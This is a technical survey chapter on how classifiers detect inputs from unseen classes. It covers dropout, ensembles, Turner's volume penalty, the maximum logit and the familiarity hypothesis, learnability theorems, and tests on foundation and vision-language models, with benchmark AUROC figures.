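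In the chapter's example of uncertainty guiding action, a quadrotor and a small car moved slowly in unfamiliar surroundings and sped up as their uncertainty fell. This is a gradual version of Dietterich's advice to remove energy. A robot moving at half speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy in a collision, and its designers do not have to choose a single uncertainty threshold at which it stops.

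Christian next considers actions that cannot be undone. In 2017, doctors in Miami found "Do Not Resuscitate" tattooed on an unconscious man's chest, and their first instinct was to avoid the irreversible choice. AI safety researchers have tried to give machines a similar caution, for example by penalizing actions that reduce the number of states an agent can still reach. This suggests refining the safety action to prefer whatever keeps the most options open. On an icy road, easing off the accelerator usually does this better than braking hard. But "irreversible" is difficult to define for a machine, and some penalties have led agents to undo their own useful work to reduce their measured impact.

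### Doubt among known classes and evidence of a new one

Measuring uncertainty with dropout only partly addresses the open category problem. Each run of a network with dropout produces probabilities that add up to 1 across the known classes, so their average does too, and the method never assigns a probability to "none of these". High uncertainty may hint that an input belongs to an unknown class, but it can also mean only that it is unclear which known class is right.

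Let pₜ be the class probabilities from run t, and p̄ their average over T runs. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. The disagreement between runs is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Three invented cases with two known classes show what these quantities can detect.

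| Probabilities in the separate runs | Total uncertainty, H(p̄) | Disagreement, I |
|---|---|---|
| All runs give 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half the runs give 100% to one class, half to the other | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All runs give 98% and 2% | 0.14 bits | 0 |

A specimen that could be either of two known species might produce the first row. An alien that resembles one known species could produce the last row, and neither measure would raise an alarm. The runs share weights learned from the same images, so if a leaf's outline resembles a mayfly in one run, it is likely to do so in most of the others, and the classifier can consistently give the same wrong answer.

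An ensemble combines several models, and it might do better because they are trained separately and share less. But random forests are also ensembles, and more training data had only made them more confident about unseen classes. Ensembles of neural networks have had more encouraging results. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Adding networks made the ensemble more uncertain about the letters, while dropout still produced high confidence on some of them.

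In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir also tested digit classifiers on letters. Dropout and ensembles were both more uncertain than an ordinary network, and a network trained to estimate how much evidence it had for each class was much more uncertain still. High uncertainty is useful for detecting inputs from unseen classes, but it is a questionable answer when the question is which known class an input most resembles, since a letter B looks more like an 8 than a 2.

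Dropout has helped in some realistic settings. Dimity Miller and colleagues, in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2018), used it in a robot vision system that encountered unknown objects. It increased recall by 12.3% at the same precision as a standard network. Recall here is the share of known objects found, not the alien detection rate. Dropout therefore made unknown objects interfere less with the detection of known ones, which is a more modest gain than reliably detecting the unknown objects.

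The benefit of ensembles may not come from disagreement among their members at all. Guoxuan Xia and Christos-Savvas Bouganis tested this in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), using networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On some sets of unfamiliar images, mutual information, a measure of disagreement, did 30 to 40% worse than the entropy of a single network, by a common measure of detection error. Averaging the members' anomaly scores worked better. These results count against the simple view that members disagree mainly on unfamiliar inputs.

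Letters are also fairly easy aliens for a digit classifier. Dietterich reports a harder test with 80 classes of small photographs as known and 20 related classes as aliens. A single network's entropy gave an AUROC of 0.68, and its highest class probability gave 0.67. Dietterich calls such scores measures of "indecision", and they only slightly beat chance. Ensembles could improve on these figures, but the experiments give no sign that they would close most of the gap.

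### Turner's proposal to penalize volume

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who was then a doctoral student at Oregon State, wanted to prevent the overgeneralization. *Ambiguity Detection*, posted in March 2018, and its later version, *Open-Category Classification*, propose making "unknown" the default answer for most of the input space. Training would minimize prediction error plus two penalties, one for the classifier's complexity and one for the volume of input space it assigned to known classes. The volume penalty would shrink the oversized regions, and the complexity penalty would stop the classifier from drawing a tiny, contorted region around the training images alone. A commenter noted that the volume term has to be added to the error, not multiplied by it, because a classifier could reduce the product to zero by calling everything unknown.

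The main obstacle Turner identified was measuring the volume. One can count the inputs that reach each leaf of a decision tree, but a neural network has far too many possible input images to enumerate, and random samples reveal little. Turner preferred to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers and look for the outer shell of each known region, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies there. In 100 dimensions, the outer 5% of a ball's radius contains 99.4% of its volume. The computation needed for the search would still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the first post, Turner had also worried that a compressed space might not represent unseen inputs properly. In the later version, Turner no longer treated this as disqualifying, but still required enough room for unknown inputs to land outside the known regions.

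Neither post reports an experiment, although Turner suggested starting with input spaces small enough to enumerate. The larger problem may be that volume is a poor guide to which aliens a system will encounter. Nearly all possible images look like static, so a classifier could reject the static, assign almost no volume to known classes, and still accept every leaf and unlisted mayfly as a known insect. Compression would help only if it preserved the features that distinguish the leaves and unlisted mayflies from the known insects.

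## Detecting new classes with deep networks, 2020 to 2026

### Anomaly detectors on learned features

A deep network's second-to-last layer compresses each image into a list of numbers, called features, and each logit is a weighted sum of them. If the features preserve what separates new classes from known ones, an anomaly detector could work on them instead of on the pixels. Garrepalli, Fern and Dietterich (2022) tested this in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 80 classes as known and 20 as aliens. The table gives average results over five random divisions of the classes.

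| Anomaly score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Local outlier factor, on the features | 0.44 |
| Isolation forest, on the features | 0.51 |
| Low maximum softmax probability | 0.67 |
| Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 0.68 |
| Low maximum logit | 0.72 |

The local outlier factor compares an input's distance from its nearest neighbors with those neighbors' distances from their own nearest neighbors. Neither this method nor the isolation forest did better than guessing.

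This makes the 2018 guarantee less useful, because a detector whose scores are no better than random must reject 95% of known-class inputs to catch 95% of aliens. The maximum logit would not help much. If both groups' scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.72 would still mean rejecting about 80% of known-class inputs to catch the same share of aliens.

Garrepalli trained an "oracle" to find out whether the features lacked the necessary information or the scores failed to extract it. The oracle was a random forest that learned from labelled aliens to tell them from known-class images, using only the network's features. Such a detector can't be used in practice, but it shows roughly how much information the features contain. The better of two oracles reached 0.80, so the features contained usable information that the scores missed. Retraining the network with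 the alien classes included raised the figure only to 0.82. On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four alien ones, the maximum logit scored 0.78, the oracle 0.91, and the oracle on a retrained network 0.99.

Training the network to reconstruct each image as well as classify it helped a little. The maximum logit rose from 0.717 to 0.724 on CIFAR-100, and the oracle to 0.83. But in a talk on this work, *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021) warned that the group had used labelled test data to choose the balance between the two tasks. The classifiers' low accuracy, about 56% on CIFAR-100, also turned out to matter.

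The distance methods probably failed because they flag outliers, and the aliens were not outliers. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, plotted the features of a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Training had moved the known classes outward into separate clusters, while most images from the other four classes stayed near the center. A detector that flags points far from the rest will tend to score the known classes as more unusual than the new ones, which may explain how a score can do slightly worse than chance.

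### Why the maximum logit carries more information

Suppose a classifier has three known classes. An insect that could be either of two similar known species produces the logits (4, 4, −8), and a leaf produces (1, −0.5, −0.5). Softmax gives the insect a top probability of 50% and the leaf 69%, so a detector based on confidence wrongly rates the insect as more likely to belong to a new class. A detector based on the maximum logit, which is 4 for the insect and 1 for the leaf, correctly rates the leaf as more likely to be new. Softmax discards the difference between strong evidence for two classes, as with the insect, and weak evidence for one, as with the leaf.

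Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, attributed the strength of this evidence to how networks are trained. Each logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them, so doubling the feature vector doubles every logit. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With logits (5, 0, 0), the loss is 0.013 if the first class is correct and 5.0 if it is not. Doubling the logits changes these losses to 0.0001 and 10. Training therefore lengthens the feature vectors of images that the network classifies correctly and keeps those of difficult images short.

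Aliens also tend to produce short vectors, as difficult images of known classes do. When Vaze and colleagues tracked a network on CIFAR-10, the vectors for known and unknown classes had similar average lengths at first, but those for known classes then grew much longer. Softmax hides most of that growth. Doubling the logits in the example above raises the top probability only from 98.7% to 99.99%.

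The training loss and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the logits' overall level depends partly on incidental details of training. Dietterich and Guyer note that their networks started with small weights and that training penalized large ones, which kept each feature's weights summing to about zero across the classes. Logits from a network trained differently might be less useful for detection.

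### Ordinary classifiers that rival specialized methods

By 2021 researchers had published many specialized methods for open set recognition, and reported large gains for most of them over the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. Vaze and colleagues found that much of the gain came from comparing the methods with a badly trained classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown, the usual published baseline was an AUROC of 0.577, from a network trained for only 30 passes through the data. Training for 100 passes gave 0.689. Longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and other standard techniques raised accuracy on the known classes from 64.3% to 84.2%, and the AUROC of the maximum logit reached 0.830.

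The table compares this improved classifier with ARPL+CS, one of the best specialized methods. For each class, ARPL+CS learns a point that represents what lies outside that class, and it also trains on artificial confusing examples. The last column shows the results for ARPL+CS with the same improved training.

| Benchmark | Published softmax baseline | Improved classifier, maximum logit | ARPL+CS, as published | ARPL+CS, improved training |
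|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Street-view house numbers | 0.886 | 0.971 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.936 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR, 10 unknown classes | 0.816 | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR, 50 unknown classes | 0.805 | 0.965 | 0.951 | 0.967 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.577 | 0.830 | 0.782 | 0.825 |

The two methods perform about equally well when both are well trained. Most of the improvement over the old baseline came from the better classifier rather than the switch to logits, since that classifier reached an AUROC of 0.827 on Tiny ImageNet with softmax probabilities. The switch helped more on CIFAR-10, where it raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936.

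Across these benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95. On ImageNet, it was nearly perfect within one family of networks. Across different kinds of network, it was 0.88 or 0.63, depending on which classes were unknown. An easy data set may raise both accuracy and AUROC, so the correlation doesn't establish that accuracy causes better detection. But the same pattern appeared in the Tiny ImageNet experiment, where only the training changed.

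Most of these benchmarks are easier than the insect survey, because a network trained on airplanes and trucks only has to reject classes like bees and porcupines. Vaze and colleagues therefore built harder tests, ranking unknown classes by their similarity to known ones. With 100 known bird species, the maximum logit scored 0.883 on the less similar unknown species and 0.793 on the more similar ones. With 1,000 known ImageNet classes, it scored 0.787 and 0.728. Similarity mattered much more than the number of unknown classes. Increasing the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.6 percentage points. A stream survey would have more trouble with one unlisted mayfly that resembles a known one than with many kinds of trash.

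Better classifiers were also better at detecting aliens, which was puzzling. Seven bits are enough to name one of 80 classes, so a network trained only to classify could discard everything else in the image. In the 2021 talk, Dietterich asked why networks did not become more specialized and lose the ability to detect novelty, and said that the group had no theory. Vaze and colleagues suggested that more accurate classifiers also have better-calibrated confidence, so they assign lower confidence to unfamiliar images. Dietterich and Alexander Guyer soon proposed another explanation, based on the networks' features.

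### The familiarity hypothesis

According to the familiarity hypothesis, a low maximum logit mainly reflects the absence of features that the network learned from known classes, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network that has never seen an elephant would give one a low score because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features for known animals' heads, and the trunk and tusks would have little effect on the score.

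Dietterich and Guyer counted active features. At one activation threshold, images from known CIFAR-10 classes activated about ten features on average, and images from new classes about six. They then checked whether the missing activity came from the object or from its background, using PASCAL photographs with outlined objects. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven, including cats, cars and sofas. In copies of the known-class photographs, they heavily blurred the object and left the background sharp, so any feature that responded differently to the two versions had to depend on the object.

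They called a feature a presence feature for a class if blurring lowered its average activation on images of that class, and an absence feature if blurring raised it. A feature's weight in the class's logit can also be positive or negative, which makes four types. Dietterich and Guyer then measured how much each type lowered the maximum logit of a new-class image, compared with the average for known images of the class that the network had chosen. These are the results for the image with the lowest maximum logit of all:

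| | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Presence feature | 6.23 | 0.13 |
| Absence feature | 0.05 | 1.11 |

Positive presence features, the familiar parts that count in favor of a class, accounted for 83% of the total and for almost all the variation in score among the 857 new-class images. Detection was most accurate where their effect was largest.

The experiment shows convincingly that missing familiar features lower the score, but the low figure for negative presence features is less convincing evidence that new features do not. If the network were detecting novelty, one would expect features such as wings to count against the class "dog". But pictures of dogs contain no wings, so blurring the dogs has no effect on a wing feature. The experiment would class that feature as neutral and omit it from the four totals.

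Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions of the hypothesis. They expected the maximum logit to outperform the Mahalanobis method, which measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average. The Mahalanobis method weights the features the same way for every class, while the maximum logit weights them separately for each class. The maximum logit scored higher on all five tests, including CIFAR-10 (0.883 to 0.597) and the harder ImageNet test (0.732 to 0.515).

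The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look like an object from a new class. Blurring the known objects in the PASCAL images cut the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. In the insect survey, a specimen lying partly under a leaf or missing its legs might cause a false alarm for the same reason.

Finally, they predicted that training on extra classes would produce more specific features and so improve detection. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100 and ten alien ones, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The detector took the maximum logit over only the ten known classes, so it could mistake an alien only for one of those ten. Garrepalli's detector could mistake an alien for any of 80 classes, which may reconcile this result with Garrepalli's conclusion that detection gets harder as the number of known classes grows. Extra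 classes seem to help when the network trains on them but the detector ignores their logits.

A detector that measures familiarity can also miss new classes, which is worse than raising false alarms. In the 2024 talk, Dietterich gave the example of an elephant with wings. A network that knows elephants would accept it as an elephant, because all the elephant features are present and the wings have no effect. A photograph that contains both a known object and a new one should also pass, unless the system first separates the objects and scores each one. An attacker could hide a new object by altering the image to raise any one class's logit. Aliens that simply resemble a known class can pass too. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confuse new categories with similar known ones at high confidence. An unlisted mayfly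 has nearly all the features of a listed one, so under the familiarity hypothesis the network should accept it.

### When detection can be learned at all

Better methods might avoid these failures, but any method that learns from known-class examples alone has limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the task learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best possible for its family of classifiers as the training data grow. The same rate of improvement must hold for every combination of known and alien distributions under consideration. They prove that the task is not learnable when every possible combination is considered, except in trivial cases where all the classifiers accept and reject the same inputs.

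Overlap between known-class inputs and aliens is one obstacle. Suppose that 10% of known-class inputs and 50% of aliens look exactly alike. Among 1,000 inputs with an alien fraction of 0.1, these lookalikes are 90 known-class inputs and 50 aliens, so accepting them all causes fewer errors than rejecting them. If the alien fraction is 0.5, they are 50 known-class inputs and 250 aliens, so rejecting them is better. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which choice is better.

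The task can remain unlearnable even when known and new classes don't overlap. Training examples cover only part of the region where known-class inputs occur, and inputs from new classes could fall in the gaps. Fang and colleagues prove that for fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is little practical help because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible color images of the size used in CIFAR.

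They also have positive results. If there are only finitely many possible known-class distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best result on the known classes and on every alien distribution that might accompany them. This is plausible when aliens differ clearly in both content and style, as leaves differ from insects. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. A user may therefore still not know in advance how much data to collect.

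These theorems do not contradict the 2018 guarantee, because the 2018 method also receives an unlabelled mixture containing aliens. The mixture provides information that known-class examples cannot.

### The 2025 argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue more broadly against using classifiers to detect aliens. A logit score measures whether the network is unsure which known label applies, and a feature score measures whether an input's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input belongs to a new class. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis method scored only 0.537. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, logit-based scores set to accept 95% of known-class images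 also accepted more than 60% of aliens on average.

They also tested several common remedies, including adding an "other" class. A network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. This supports Dietterich's objection that nobody can collect examples of every alien class.

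Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. It improved detection of new classes on most of the benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known-class images with noise or other distortions. Bayesian methods became less useful for detection as the training set grew, much as the insect group's random forests had become more confident about unseen classes.

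Modelling the inputs directly also has a limit. A detector based on P(x) flags inputs that are rare among the known classes, but the best evidence that an input is alien is the ratio of its probability among aliens to its probability among known-class inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs are normally distributed around 0 and aliens around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the known inputs far to the left gives larger numbers higher scores and has an AUROC of 0.92, but there would be no reason to choose it without knowing where the aliens were.

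The argument is a good explanation of why these scores have no guarantee, but it is a weaker reason to abandon them, since an imperfect proxy can still be useful. The maximum logit often does far better than chance, and even plain softmax scores performed well in the 2025 insect comparison.

### Foundation models

In 2024 Dietterich reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.91 for the maximum logit and hoped for better results from foundation models, which train on as much varied data as their developers can find. A Onewheel, an electric skateboard with a single large wheel, might still be new to such a model, but the model should have features that represent it and separate it from known objects. The experiment with 80 extra classes supports this idea on a small scale.

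Li and colleagues tested it on DINOv2, a much larger image model pretrained on internet-scale data. The known classes came from ImageNet and the aliens from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes outside ImageNet. Larger models and more data improved the features, but slowly. With the largest model, even an oracle trained on labelled aliens fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC, and the best practical score did considerably worse. Choosing the most relevant features would have closed much of the gap, but which features were most relevant depended on the aliens. In a smaller network, the features that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

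Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which is too strong. Their oracle was a linear classifier, and Dietterich had observed in 2021 that linear models cannot easily use some of the information in a network's features. A more flexible detector might use more of it. But the test may overstate how well large models would detect something that did not exist when they were trained. Their internet-scale training data probably includes many of the supposedly alien classes, which makes those classes easier to detect. Vaze and colleagues had already noticed an unusually good result from a network whose pretraining included some of the "unseen" classes.

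Vision-language models still face the open category problem. A model such as CLIP learns to match images with captions. To classify an image, the user supplies a list of class names, and the model picks the one that matches best. The user can add a class by typing its name, but the model still gives any object missing from the list one of the listed names. Dimity Miller and colleagues tested such models in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) and found that they frequently misclassified unlisted objects. Adding more names to the list made both classification and the detection of unlisted objects worse.
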